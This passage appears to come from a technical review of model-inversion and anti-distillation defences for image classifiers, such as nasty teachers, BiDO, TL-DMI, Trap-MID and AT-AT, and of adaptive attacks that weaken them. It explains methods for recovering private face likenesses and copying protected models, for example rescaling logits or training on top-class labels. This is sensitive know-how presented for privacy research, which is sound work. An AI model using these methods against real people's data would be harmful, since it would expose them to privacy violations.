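Some defences against inversion produce this effect deliberately. Zhou and colleagues describe negative label smoothing, which trains a network on targets above 100% for the correct class and below zero for the others. They say this moves the images that best satisfy the attacker's loss away from the private photographs. They also describe GAN-ID, which protects a single class by adding generated decoys during training, so that inverting that class gives a misleading result. It needs public data. Ma and colleagues designed their loss to spoil distillation, but it could have a similar side effect.

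The strength of the effect would depend on how large the extra peaks are at a temperature of 1, which DeepInversion's classification loss uses. Ma and colleagues plot the peaks only after softening the scores, which makes the peaks look larger. One could test the effect directly by comparing the nasty teacher's ordinary cross-entropy on real test photographs with its cross-entropy on its own inversion images. If the two are about equal, the extra peaks do little to push the search away from real images.

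A better test would change DeepInversion's target for each class from 100% for that class to the nasty teacher's average probabilities over real photographs of it. In the example, the target for "cat" would be 88.1% cat and 11.9% dog, and the only features that match it are 8 and 0, those of the real photograph. If the new targets made the images clear, the extra peaks would be the cause of the distortion. An attacker without the training photographs could estimate the targets from public pictures of the same kinds of object.

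### A conflict with the stored statistics

DeepInversion's feature term should pull in the opposite direction. The nasty teacher's stored means and variances come from real photographs passed through that same network, so a varied batch of real photographs still matches them closely. Such a batch also has a low classification loss in an ordinary network, but the loss would be higher in a nasty teacher. The search might then end at a compromise that minimizes neither term, which could cause some of the noise in the pictures.

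The strength of the conflict depends on the loss weights. Suppose a third of the batch should show cats, the second feature in the example is a channel with stored statistics, and every cat image moves to −6 on that channel. The channel's mean over the batch then falls by 2. With a feature weight of 1, the lowest that Yin and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, this could add about 2 to the loss, while the cats' lower cross-entropy would subtract only about 0.04 when averaged over the batch. The total loss would then rise unless images of other classes moved the opposite way and restored the mean. Even then, the variance would probably be wrong. So if DeepInversion ran with its usual weights, the extra peaks alone may not explain strongly mixed images.

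One could test for a conflict by recording the two terms separately and repeating the search over a wide range of feature weights. If the terms conflict, no weight will bring both terms as low for the nasty teacher's images as for the normal network's. One could also run the feature term without a classification loss, then add the loss and increase its weight. If the images start out clean and become distorted as the weight increases, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. The attack can still produce useful images without a classification loss, since Luo and colleagues trained an accurate student on images made this way.

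Stored statistics can also produce mixed images on their own, as Hong and colleagues found with teachers trained by non-transferable learning. This method trains a network to work on one dataset and fail on another. Each training batch contains images from both, so the batch-normalisation layers record averages of the mixture. When they used a generator to invert an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they got images resembling CIFAR-10 photographs. A network they had trained to work on CIFAR-10 and fail on digits produced images that combined the two.

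They trace this partly to the penalty on stored statistics, which favours images that match the mixture. They attribute the rest to a loss that rewards the generator when the teacher and student disagree, since this kind of teacher responds very differently to the two datasets. Without the statistics penalty, the generator no longer has to make images like those in the forbidden dataset, but its images are worse.

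The mixed images in this case reflected the training data fairly accurately, because the network had trained on both datasets. They also contained most of what a student needed. Hong and colleagues slightly altered each synthetic image to try to change the teacher's answer. They kept the images whose answer changed, because the teacher's answers on the forbidden dataset are hard to change. In one test, the teacher classified photographs of house numbers with 93.4% accuracy and was meant to fail on CIFAR-10. A student trained on all the synthetic images reached 6.4% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, while one trained on only the selected images reached 91.3%. Another generator method reached 89.1% without selection.

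This explanation does not apply to a nasty teacher, because a nasty teacher trains only on the ordinary photographs and its statistics do not come from two datasets. But the case it explains is a good reason not to assume that a mixed image has lost the information an attacker wants.

### Settings that suit only the normal network

The distortion might also come from poorly chosen settings. Yin and colleagues tuned DeepInversion's settings for CIFAR-10 on ordinary networks, including a ResNet-34. If Ma and colleagues used those settings, they had been tuned on a network with the same design and training dataset as the normal ResNet-34, but not on a nasty teacher.

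Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) report in *Plug-In Inversion* that the best weights for DeepInversion's penalties "vary wildly depending on architecture and training set". They also ran DeepInversion on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Some of the resulting images had natural colours and textures but either did not clearly show the intended class or combined their parts in a confusing way. Because an ordinary classifier can produce such images, they are not by themselves a sign of a defence.

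A fair comparison would search for the best settings for each network separately and equally thoroughly. Frank and Davis knew that DeepInversion was sensitive to its settings, so they tried more than 1,000 combinations in their test of three undefended networks and kept the one with the lowest overall loss. This criterion is doubtful if the loss terms are weighted before they are summed, since smaller weights lower the total without improving the images. A separate classifier's recognition rate, or the FID, would be a better guide. If a proper search made the nasty teacher's images as clear as the normal network's, that would mean the settings had caused the original distortion.

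One could also use Plug-In Inversion, an attack that Ghiasi and colleagues propose, which has fewer settings to adjust. It uses no image penalties or stored statistics. It starts with a small patch, then enlarges it and adds a border of noise in seven stages, with 400 updates in each. At every update it shifts the image slightly and averages the classification loss over as many as 32 randomly recoloured copies. The same settings worked on dozens of networks. Other networks recognised 77.0% of the images it produced from a vision transformer, compared with 35.2% for DeepDream. The colours were unnatural, but using the images as a starting point for DeepInversion produced natural colours and mostly kept the clear composition.

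If Plug-In Inversion produced clear images from the nasty teacher, the cause of the distortion would probably be DeepInversion's penalties or their weights. If its images were as mixed as DeepInversion's, the extra peaks or a change in the network's features would be more likely causes. The method would first have to be checked on a normal CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, because the CIFAR-10 examples that Ghiasi and colleagues show come from vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet.

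### Separating the last layer from the rest

The remaining possibility is that nasty training changed the features themselves. Inverting the networks from the last-layer experiments proposed earlier for students would also test this. When only the last layer of a normal network is given nasty training, the network keeps its features and stored statistics. If DeepInversion still produces distorted, mixed images from that network, the scores alone are enough to cause the distortion.

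If DeepInversion produced clear images from a nasty teacher after ordinary retraining of the last layer alone, that would mean the earlier layers had kept the visual information. It would also point to a practical weakness in the defence, because an attacker with the model file could try the same retraining on public photographs of the same ten classes before running DeepInversion.

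## Whether a student can still learn from a nasty teacher

The nasty teacher's inversion images might look poor because its scores no longer contain much information about the classes. Training a student network on only those scores can test this. If the student classifies real photographs well, the scores must contain plenty of information about the classes, however misleading they look. Failure would be much weaker evidence, because a different student or loss might succeed with the same scores.

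### How much ordinary students lose

Ma and colleagues first trained their students on the labelled training photographs with the usual distillation loss, so the students learned from both the true labels and the teacher's scores. The table shows some results for ResNet-18 teachers.

| Dataset | Student | Labels alone | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain 5-layer network | 86.64% | 87.75% | 82.46% |
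| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.13% | 95.39% | 93.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 79.03% | 74.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17% | 74.24% | 64.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 73.11% | 3.45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 58.73% | 61.45% | 44.73% |

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 in the table lost the least accuracy compared with training on labels alone, 2.63 points. A MobileNetV2 that learned from a nasty ResNeXt-29 lost the most, 67.57 points, and ended at 1.55%, barely better than guessing.

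The collapse to 3% is a failure of training, because the MobileNetV2 also had the true labels, which were enough for 69.12% without a teacher. Any attacker who has the labels can get that result by ignoring the teacher. Against such an attacker, the defence can at most remove the benefit of distillation, which was no more than about four points even with a normal teacher.

Ma and colleagues also varied the students' temperature from 1 to 20 and the weight on the teacher's scores from 0.1 to 1. The nasty teacher harmed students at every setting, though less when its scores had a small weight. All these tests used the ordinary distillation loss.

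Ma and colleagues then distilled a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18 without the original photographs or labels, using DAFL, which trains a generator to supply the images. Replacing the normal teacher with a nasty one lowered the student's accuracy from 92.49% to 86.15% on CIFAR-10, and from 71.06% to 65.67% on CIFAR-100. Guessing would score 10% and 1% respectively, so on both datasets the nasty teacher's student kept about 92% of the above-chance accuracy that the normal teacher's student reached. Most of the teacher's function therefore still transferred, even though DAFL did nothing to get round the defence. Ma and colleagues argue that such a drop would be unacceptable in uses such as autonomous driving, and they may be right.

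### Teaching only the early layers

Kundu and colleagues tried to limit how much of the student the misleading scores could affect. They attached a small extra classifier partway through the student and applied the teacher's scores only there. The gradient from those scores then reaches the student's early layers but not the later ones, and the student's real output layer learns from the true labels.

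A ResNet-18 student of a nasty ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 reached 72.47% accuracy when the teacher's scores were used to train its final output, and 77.19% when they were used to train an extra classifier after the first of its four blocks. Using the scores at the earlier classifier also made a normal teacher less helpful, lowering its students' accuracy by up to 1.56 points. To compensate, Kundu and colleagues added a second extra classifier, which learns from the student's own final output. They call the result a "skeptical student", and both extra classifiers can be removed after training.

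The largest improvement was 59.49 points, when a MobileNetV2 student of a nasty ResNet-18 went from 7.13% to 66.62% on CIFAR-100. However, the same network reached 69.24% when trained on labels alone, so it did better without the teacher. Across the 12 combinations of dataset, teacher and student, the skeptical student beat the student trained on labels alone in six, once by only 0.01 points. Even in those six, the improvement may have come from the student learning from its own output. A fair control would be a student with the same extra classifiers but no outside teacher.

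The method clearly limits the damage from a nasty teacher, but it is much weaker evidence that students learn anything useful from one.

Kundu and colleagues also found that the damage can spread to a student's own students. When an ordinary ResNet-18 student of a nasty ResNet-50 taught another student, that student reached 70.99% accuracy, 6.56 points below the result with labels alone. When a skeptical student did the teaching instead, its student reached 79.22%, 1.67 points above that baseline. The ordinary student had evidently learned the misleading pattern well enough to pass it on.

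### Softening and averaging the scores

Jandial and colleagues changed the scores the student learns from, not the student's design. Their first method, High Temperature Composition, softens the scores much more than usual, typically with a temperature of 50 or more, and mixes them with the true label. The effect can be seen with the earlier cat photograph, which had nasty logits of 8 for cat, 6 for dog and −6 for car.

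| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty scores at temperature 4 | 61.1% | 37.1% | 1.8% |
| Nasty scores at temperature 50 | 36.8% | 35.4% | 27.8% |
| Equal mixture of the temperature-50 scores and the label "cat" | 68.4% | 17.7% | 13.9% |

At a temperature of 4, the false peak makes "dog" about 20 times as probable as "car". In the mixture, the two have similar probabilities, and the correct class is much more probable than either.

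This method raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student of a nasty ResNet-18 from 3.15% to 71.01% on CIFAR-100. The same student architecture reached 68.90% when trained on labels alone and 72.75% with a normal teacher. In all 13 combinations that Jandial and colleagues tried, the student beat the one trained on labels alone, by 0.11 to 2.86 points.

This may not be entirely due to the teacher. As the temperature rises, the teacher's list of probabilities becomes flatter, and Ye and colleagues point out that distillation turns into label smoothing in the limit. Label smoothing mixes the true label with a completely flat list, and it can improve a network without any teacher. Jandial and colleagues also searched a grid of settings for their own methods but used fixed settings for ordinary distillation.

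Their second method, Sequence of Contrastive Models, is meant to cancel the false peaks by averaging the scores of several networks. The attacker trains a chain of new classifiers, each made to diverge from the one before. Each network has different false peaks, so the average should mainly keep the resemblances between classes that the networks share. On CIFAR-100, the KL divergence from the original ResNet-18's scores was 14.64 before averaging and 5.84 after. A ShuffleNetV2 student trained on the averaged scores reached 75.23% accuracy, slightly better than the 74.43% it reached with a normal teacher.

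But to do this, the attacker has to train full classifiers on labelled photographs. An attacker who can do that can train a normal teacher and has little need for the nasty one. The method is therefore a poor test of how much information the nasty teacher's own scores contain.

### Learning without true labels

A cleaner test gives the student real photographs without their labels, so it can learn about the classes only from the teacher. Jandial and colleagues ran this test with two students.

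| Student | Nasty teacher, ordinary distillation, no labels | Nasty teacher, softened scores, no labels | True labels, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 | 82.64% | 87.48% | 86.31% |
| ShuffleNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 64.41% | 74.17% | 71.43% |

Both students trained on softened scores did better than the same networks trained on the true labels. Label smoothing cannot explain this, since a flat list of scores does not indicate which class a photograph belongs to. Two students are a small sample, but the result is the best evidence that a nasty teacher's scores still contain most of what a student needs.

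An attacker could also discard the scores and keep only the class that the teacher ranks first. *ADS-C* tested this against a defence that distorts the scores that a query service returns but never changes the top class. The attacker had unlabelled photographs similar to the teacher's training data.

| What the student learned from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended scores | 81.44% | 47.34% |
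| Defended scores | 51.80% | 29.95% |
| Top class only | 81.55% | 47.01% |

The student learned much less from the defended scores than from the top class alone. Any classifier that gives its customers accurate answers also gives accurate labels to someone who wants to copy it. The paper did not test nasty teachers, but training on the top class alone should work on them too, because they choose the right class almost as often as normal teachers do.

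### Comparing students with label smoothing

In 2025, Ye and colleagues tested nasty teachers against seven distillation methods, including the softening method of Jandial and colleagues. They compared each student with one trained without a teacher but with label smoothing, which is a fairer comparison for a method that may itself be smoothing labels.

| Dataset | Teacher and student | Label smoothing, no teacher | Ordinary distillation | High Temperature Composition | Best of the seven methods |
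|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, VGG-11 | 71.94% | 71.40% | 70.77% | 73.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65% | 72.44% | 70.75% | 72.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, VGG-11 | 71.94% | 72.01% | 70.16% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 78.76% | 78.41% | 77.94% | 79.26% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 63.56% | 63.27% | 63.50% | 64.67% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61% | 59.57% | 60.98% | 61.55% |

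High Temperature Composition did worse than label smoothing in five of the six pairs, so much of its earlier advantage over plain labels may well have come from smoothing. The best method beat label smoothing every time, but by only 0.09 to 1.50 points on CIFAR-100. With seven attempts at each pair, the smallest of these margins could be due to chance.

The method from *Markov Knowledge Distillation* was the most consistent, beating label smoothing in all six pairs by 0.05 to 1.50 points. This makes nasty teachers "fully distillable" by that paper's definition, but an attacker who already has labelled photographs gains very little by using such a teacher.

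Ordinary distillation did surprisingly well in these tests. A ResNet-18 student of a nasty ResNet-50 scored 78.41% on CIFAR-100, only 0.35 points below label smoothing. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the same pair of designs scored 71.94%, 5.50 points below training on labels alone. Each group trained its own networks, and different distillation settings are a likely cause of the gap. Some students still collapsed, such as a ShuffleNetV2 student of the nasty VGG-16, which scored 6.24% with decoupled distillation, one of the seven methods. So the harm from a nasty teacher depends heavily on how the attacker trains the student.

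### Learning without photographs

The defence matters more against an attacker who has no photographs, because that attacker cannot train the student on labels instead. Kundu and colleagues tested their skeptical student on CIFAR-10 with zero-shot knowledge transfer, another method that uses a generator. All the students were ResNet-18s.

| Teacher | Teacher's attention maps | Ordinary student | Skeptical student |
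|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ResNet-34 | Used | 93.41% | 93.52% |
| Nasty ResNet-34 | Used | 87.70% | 91.76% |
| Normal ResNet-50 | Used | 90.54% | 91.93% |
| Nasty ResNet-50 | Used | 80.34% | 86.14% |
| Normal ResNet-50 | Not used | 22.08% | 80.71% |
| Nasty ResNet-50 | Not used | 20.95% | 79.93% |

With the attention maps, the skeptical design recovered 4.06 points from the nasty ResNet-34, which was most of the loss, and 5.80 points from the nasty ResNet-50, which was a little over half. But attention maps summarise the teacher's internal responses, which an attacker who sees only the teacher's scores does not have.

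Without the maps, the improvement was 58.98 points by the figures in the table, but this is little evidence about the defence, because ordinary students of the normal teacher failed too. The skeptical students reached 79.93% with the nasty teacher and 80.71% with the normal one, so in that test the nasty training lowered the attacker's result by less than a point.

Jandial and colleagues added their softening method to DAFL, also on CIFAR-10. Student accuracy rose from 16.38% to 26.03% for a plain network, from 41.79% to 52.96% for a MobileNetV2, and from 70.04% to 76.29% for a ShuffleNetV2. The best student was still about 15 points below the same network trained on real photographs and labels. The paper gives no results for a normal teacher, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the defence. DAFL may work badly with these students even without it.

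A data-free attack may also fail because the attacker chose the wrong synthetic images. Hong and colleagues found that training teachers to work on one dataset and fail on another could almost completely stop ordinary data-free copying, but selecting images as described earlier largely overcame this.

Copying the teacher's function does not require recovering its training photographs, though. DAFL's images are unrecognisable even when the teacher is normal, so the student that scored 86.15% is not evidence either way on whether anyone could get clear pictures from a nasty teacher. The result does show that a generator can use the teacher to find inputs that produce informative scores. This makes it harder to argue from distorted DeepInversion images that the network's information about its classes is out of reach. Even if no student could learn anything from the teacher's scores, that would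 not prove the photographs were safe, because the network's weights could still retain details of a particular photograph.

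## How other inversion defences hold up against stronger attacks

The nasty teacher's distorted images come from a single attack, but defences for face-recognition networks have undergone harder tests. Researchers designed these defences specifically to stop inversion and reported large drops in the attacker's success. When other researchers changed the attack or the way of scoring it, some of the protection disappeared.

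### Searching a generator instead of the pixels

Attacks on face networks now rarely optimise pixels directly. In generative inversion, the attacker takes an image generator that has already learned from public photographs of other people, and searches the generator's inputs:

$$\min_z\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(G(z)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z)$$

Here *G* turns a list of numbers *z* into a face, *f* is the classifier under attack, and *y* is the targeted person. The term $\mathcal{R}$ keeps *z* in the range where the generator works well. The attacker adjusts only *z*, until the classifier classifies the generated face as the target.

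Every candidate is a plausible face, so the search cannot end in the meaningless patterns that pixel optimisation often produces. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain this with some geometry. The classifier's gradient *g* gives a desired change for every pixel, and in ordinary networks it looks like noise. If *J* is the matrix that describes how each pixel responds to a small change in *z*, then one step of the search changes the picture by approximately

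$$-\eta\,JJ^{\top}g$$

where η is the step size. Suppose a picture has two pixels and the generator can only brighten or darken them together, so that *J* is a column of two ones. A gradient of (3, −1) then changes both pixels by −2η. The part of the gradient that would have moved them in opposite directions has no effect, because the generator cannot make such a picture. With a real generator, the changes that survive are those that turn one face into another.

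The usual test is PPA (Plug & Play Attacks), which Lukas Struppek and colleagues published in 2022. It uses an image generator to produce many random faces, keeps those the classifier scores highest for the target person, and optimises the generator inputs that produced them. It then keeps the results that still score well after random cropping and similar changes. The generator is typically trained on a public collection of faces that includes none of the people in the classifier's training set.

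To score an attack, researchers train a separate evaluator, usually an Inception-v3 network, on the same private photographs. Attack accuracy is the share of inversion images that the evaluator assigns to the targeted person. On FaceScrub, which contains photographs of 530 celebrities, random guessing would score about 0.2%. An image can count as a success without matching any training photograph, so attack accuracy measures whether the attacker obtained a likeness, not whether they reconstructed a training record.

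### Five defences

The defences that matter most here work in different ways:

- BiDO adds two penalties to training. They make the network's internal responses depend less on the input picture and more on the correct label.
- TL-DMI starts from a network trained on public images, freezes its early layers, and trains only the later ones on the private photographs, so that fewer weights can store private information.
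- MIDRE, by Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, covers a randomly placed square of every training photograph. The network never sees a whole picture in any one pass.
- Negative label smoothing, which came up earlier, trains the network on exaggerated targets and so makes it overconfident.
- Trap-MID, by Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, blends a faint pattern for each person into training pictures and teaches the network to identify any picture with that pattern as that person. The attack then tends to find the pattern instead of the face.

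Tran and colleagues report that in one test, covering 40% of each photograph cut attack accuracy from 88.67% to 27.75%, while the classifier's accuracy rose by 1.83 points. Liu and Chen prove that a more effective and natural-looking pattern raises a lower bound on how probable the patterned pictures are under the classifier, but they say this does not guarantee that the pattern will mislead attacks. None of these methods offers the kind of guarantee about individual photographs that differential privacy gives.

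Some of the benefit may also come from lower accuracy. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) stopped training an undefended ResNet-152 early, at a test accuracy of 91.7% instead of 95.8%. PPA's attack accuracy against it fell from 88.1% to 63.4%. Their BiDO network had a test accuracy of 92.8% and an attack accuracy of 78.0%, so stopping early gave more protection than BiDO, though test accuracy was about one point lower. TL-DMI protected much better than early stopping, with an attack accuracy of 16.3% at a test accuracy of 91.1%.

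### Why the search stops early

A generative attack starts from faces of people who are not in the classifier's training data. An ordinary classifier has low confidence on these faces, so the loss starts high and the search has to make the face more like the target to lower it. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that several defences remove this guidance by making the classifier confident on such faces, an effect they call false certainty.

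They measured it by running each network on faces of people outside its training set and averaging the highest probability it assigned to any one person. The table gives their results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub.

| Training | Average confidence on strangers | Attack accuracy (PPA) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 85.93% | 96.39% |
| BiDO | 0.60 | 49.40% | 92.54% |
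| MIDRE | 0.88 | 23.33% | 90.60% |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.90 | 16.00% | 92.21% |
| TL-DMI | 0.48 | 25.89% | 91.71% |
| Trap-MID | 0.35 | 70.39% | 93.10% |

Eight versions of each defence were also trained to similar test accuracy for BiDO, MIDRE and negative label smoothing. The versions that were more confident about people outside the training data were harder to invert, with correlations between this confidence and attack success of −0.91 to −0.96.

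In individual attacks on the ordinary network, the classifier's confidence in the target rose gradually as the generated face moved closer to the target's private photographs. In attacks on the defended networks, confidence nearly reached its maximum early on, when the face was still far from the target. The gradient then shrank, and the face barely improved.

Suppose a defended network recognises only three people, one of whom is the target. It gives a stranger's face a logit of 20 for the target and 0 for each of the other two people. It gives a real photograph of the target logits of 24, 0 and 0.

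| | Cross-entropy for the stranger's face | Cross-entropy for the real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.000000004 | 0.00000000008 |
| Temperature 10 | 0.240 | 0.167 |

The network does distinguish the two pictures, since their logits differ by 4. At a temperature of 1, however, the stranger's face already has almost no loss, and replacing it with the target's real face would lower the loss by only a few billionths. At a temperature of 10, the same change lowers the loss by 0.073, so there is still a reason to continue the search.

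Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation by dividing the logits of defended networks by a temperature and repeating the attack. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so test accuracy stayed at about 94%. As they raised the temperature from 4 to 35, average confidence on strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. (The paper's introduction gives 24% instead of 29%.) They also sharpened the outputs of an ordinary network, which raised its confidence on strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56% without changing its predictions.

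Zhang and colleagues present dividing the logits by 35 as a way to isolate a cause, but it also defeats the defence. Anyone who has the network's file can do it. The division raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84% without changing the weights, so the weights already contained the information the attack needed.

False certainty about strangers cannot fully explain why attacks are less accurate against defended networks. At a temperature of 35, the defended network was slightly less confident about strangers than the ordinary network was, yet attack accuracy was still six points lower. TL-DMI resisted the attack well, although its confidence was only slightly raised. A later version of BiDO, which also trains on pictures of strangers, lowered confidence on them from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49.40% to 52.39%.

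Overconfidence is also a problem for the network's users. A face-recognition system should reject people who are not on its list, and it usually does so when its confidence is low. An overconfident network may instead match a stranger to a listed person with near certainty, which is a serious failure in uses such as a police watchlist.

### Changing the attack

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, asked how much of the reported protection depends on PPA's standard settings. An adaptive attack changes its loss or settings to suit the defence. Researchers who study adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier, have long expected defences to survive adaptive attacks, but inversion researchers have mostly used published attack settings.

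Smith and colleagues tested 13 kinds of training: nine defences, three ordinary techniques for improving a classifier, and no defence. They used each kind to train two network designs on two face collections, then ran three versions of PPA on every classifier, for 156 combinations. All three versions used the same generator and classifiers. The two new versions replaced PPA's specialised loss with cross-entropy or a close variant, and let the search take larger steps. A larger step may carry the search past a poor solution where a smaller one would get stuck, and the cross-entropy variant still gives a useful gradient when the classifier is nearly certain.

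The table shows results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. The last column gives the highest of the three attack accuracies, so its values cannot be lower than those in the column before it.

| Training | Test accuracy | Standard PPA | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
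| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

With the improved attack, attack accuracy rose more than sixfold against negative label smoothing, which had looked like one of the best defences. Trap-MID leaked more under this attack than an undefended network had appeared to leak under standard PPA. The changes to the attack were the same for every network, so an attack designed around one defence might do better still.

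The undefended network also became easier to attack, so a fair comparison measures each defence against it under the same attack. Compared with no defence, negative label smoothing lowered attack accuracy by 71.8 points under standard PPA and by 27.7 points under the strongest version, which is still a substantial benefit. TL-DMI's reduction shrank only from 67.2 points to 51.0, while Trap-MID's fell from 42.2 to 9.6. The defences therefore do lower attack accuracy, but tests with the standard attack greatly overstated the benefit of several of them.

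The size of the effect also depends on the data and the attack. On CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs, the changes raised attack accuracy against negative label smoothing only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Smith and colleagues also applied them to IF-GMI, an attack that adjusts the generator's internal features as well as its inputs. There, the changes raised attack accuracy against negative label smoothing from 8.7% to 53.2% and helped a little against two other defences. Against the remaining networks, they made no difference or lowered accuracy. Unmodified IF-GMI was stronger than standard PPA against some defences, reaching 77.4% against MIDRE and 63.3% against Trap-MID. A defence needs testing against a range of attacks because no single change works against every defence.

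Even designers who look for adaptive attacks can miss a successful one. Smith and colleagues report that the original tests of negative label smoothing changed PPA's loss and step size separately but never together. Trap-MID's tests included attackers who knew about the hidden patterns, and MIDRE's included attackers who knew about the covered squares. Against all three defences, the simpler change of combining a different loss with larger steps raised attack accuracy on FaceScrub considerably.

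AT-AT is the exception, but Smith and colleagues do not regard it as a practical defence, because it protects the photographs by deliberately making the classifier very easy to fool.

### What the evaluator counts as a likeness

A rise in attack accuracy could also come from the evaluator, which may respond to the same invisible patterns as the classifier under attack.

To test this, Smith and colleagues scored the same saved images with two Inception-v3 evaluators, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify pictures correctly even when they have been slightly altered to fool it, which makes the network rely more on features that people can see. The ordinary evaluator correctly identified 96.9% of real FaceScrub test photographs, and the adversarially trained one identified 93.3%.

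| Network under attack (standard PPA) | Ordinary evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| Adversarial training, mild | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial training, strong | 43.0% | 90.1% |

The network with strong adversarial training leaks about half as much as the undefended network when the ordinary evaluator scores the images, but almost twice as much when the adversarially trained evaluator scores the same images. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as the truth, which is sensible because each gave higher scores to images from networks trained in the same way as itself.

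Ho and colleagues replaced the usual evaluator with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images and text. They gave it an inversion image beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether the image showed the same person. For PPA against an undefended ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, attack accuracy was 86.84% with the usual evaluator and 30.26% with Gemini. Across 27 combinations of attack, network and data, the success rate was never above 80% with Gemini, although it was often above 90% with the usual evaluator.

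The choice of evaluator can change which defence looks best. On a ResNet-101, TL-DMI reduced attack accuracy from 84.69% to 34.17% when measured by the usual evaluator, but only from 28.68% to 25.09% when measured by Gemini. With RoLSS, a defence that removes a shortcut connection near the end of the network, attack accuracy was 43.47% by the usual evaluator and 19.46% by Gemini, so RoLSS looked weaker than TL-DMI on the first measure and stronger on the second. Ho and colleagues suggest that TL-DMI mainly stops misleading patterns from transferring to the evaluator. TL-DMI keeps the classifier's early layers unchanged when it trains on the private photographs, whereas the evaluator's early layers do learn from them, so the two networks have fewer features in common.

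Gemini also makes mistakes. Four people judged 300 inversion images, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people considered a match, but also 22.88% of those they rejected. In another comparison with human judgement, Gemini wrongly accepted 15.13% of images and the usual evaluator 43.70%. The usual evaluator's rate here is much lower than the false-positive rates of around 85% that Ho and colleagues report for PPA on FaceScrub when they treat Gemini's answers as correct. The image sets differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are a reason to be careful with Gemini's lower estimates.

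The results for negative label smoothing hold up fairly well against this objection. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack, the score from the adversarially trained evaluator also rose, from 6.9% to 47.6%. The face-recognition network FaceNet was used to measure the distance between the inversion images and the nearest private photograph of the target. This distance fell from 1.217 to 0.796, about the same as the 0.806 for an undefended network under standard PPA. However, all three measures come from neural networks, and the study did not ask people to judge the images.

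### Robust features and leakage

Torp and colleagues propose a common explanation for why some networks leak more than others. Classifiers use some features that people can see, such as the shape of a nose, and others that people cannot see but that still help tell classes apart. Tiny changes to a picture can reverse these invisible features, so researchers call them non-robust. If a network recognises someone mainly by invisible features, its gradients will give an attack little help in reconstructing that person's face.

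They trained AT-AT networks to test this idea. AT-AT is short for "anti-adversarial training", and each step works as follows:

1. Take a photograph of one person, say Anna, and choose another person at random, say Ben.
2. Compute a tiny change to the photograph that makes the current network more likely to answer "Ben".
3. Train the network to answer "Anna" for the original photograph and "Ben" for the altered one.

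Ordinary adversarial training would train the network to answer "Anna" in both cases. AT-AT instead trains it to respond to the tiny change, which contains nothing a person would recognise as Ben. Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, five with this extra step and five without. Attack accuracy was 84% without the step and 6.5% with it.

The drawback is that the AT-AT network is extremely sensitive to small changes in its input. On a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, Smith and colleagues let an adversary change every value by at most 0.0005. The undefended ResNet-152 still recognised 85.3% of the faces, while the AT-AT network recognised none. With changes of at most 0.00001, the figures were 93.9% and 11.9%. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image file would usually erase changes this small, since one brightness step in such a file is about 0.004.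 At a limit of 0.0025, which is still less than one step, the undefended network recognised only 5.4% of the faces. These measurements show a real loss of robustness, but not how much it would matter to someone using the network.

AT-AT might not withstand every attack either. It held up against general changes to PPA, but nobody seems to have designed an attack specifically for it. Zhang and colleagues trained their own AT-AT network using the same data and network design as Smith and colleagues, and got an attack accuracy of 20.69% with standard PPA, compared with Smith and colleagues' 5.8%. For a DenseNet-121 trained on CelebA, they got 56.37% with AT-AT and 65.07% with no defence.

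Torp and colleagues also found a formula that predicts attack accuracy using only a network's test accuracy and its accuracy on slightly altered pictures. It explained about 95% of the variation in attack accuracy across undefended networks and networks defended with BiDO, TL-DMI or a related defence called MID. But they fitted its five coefficients to only 18 networks. They expected the formula to fail for defences that interfere with the attack's gradients, such as negative label smoothing and Trap-MID.

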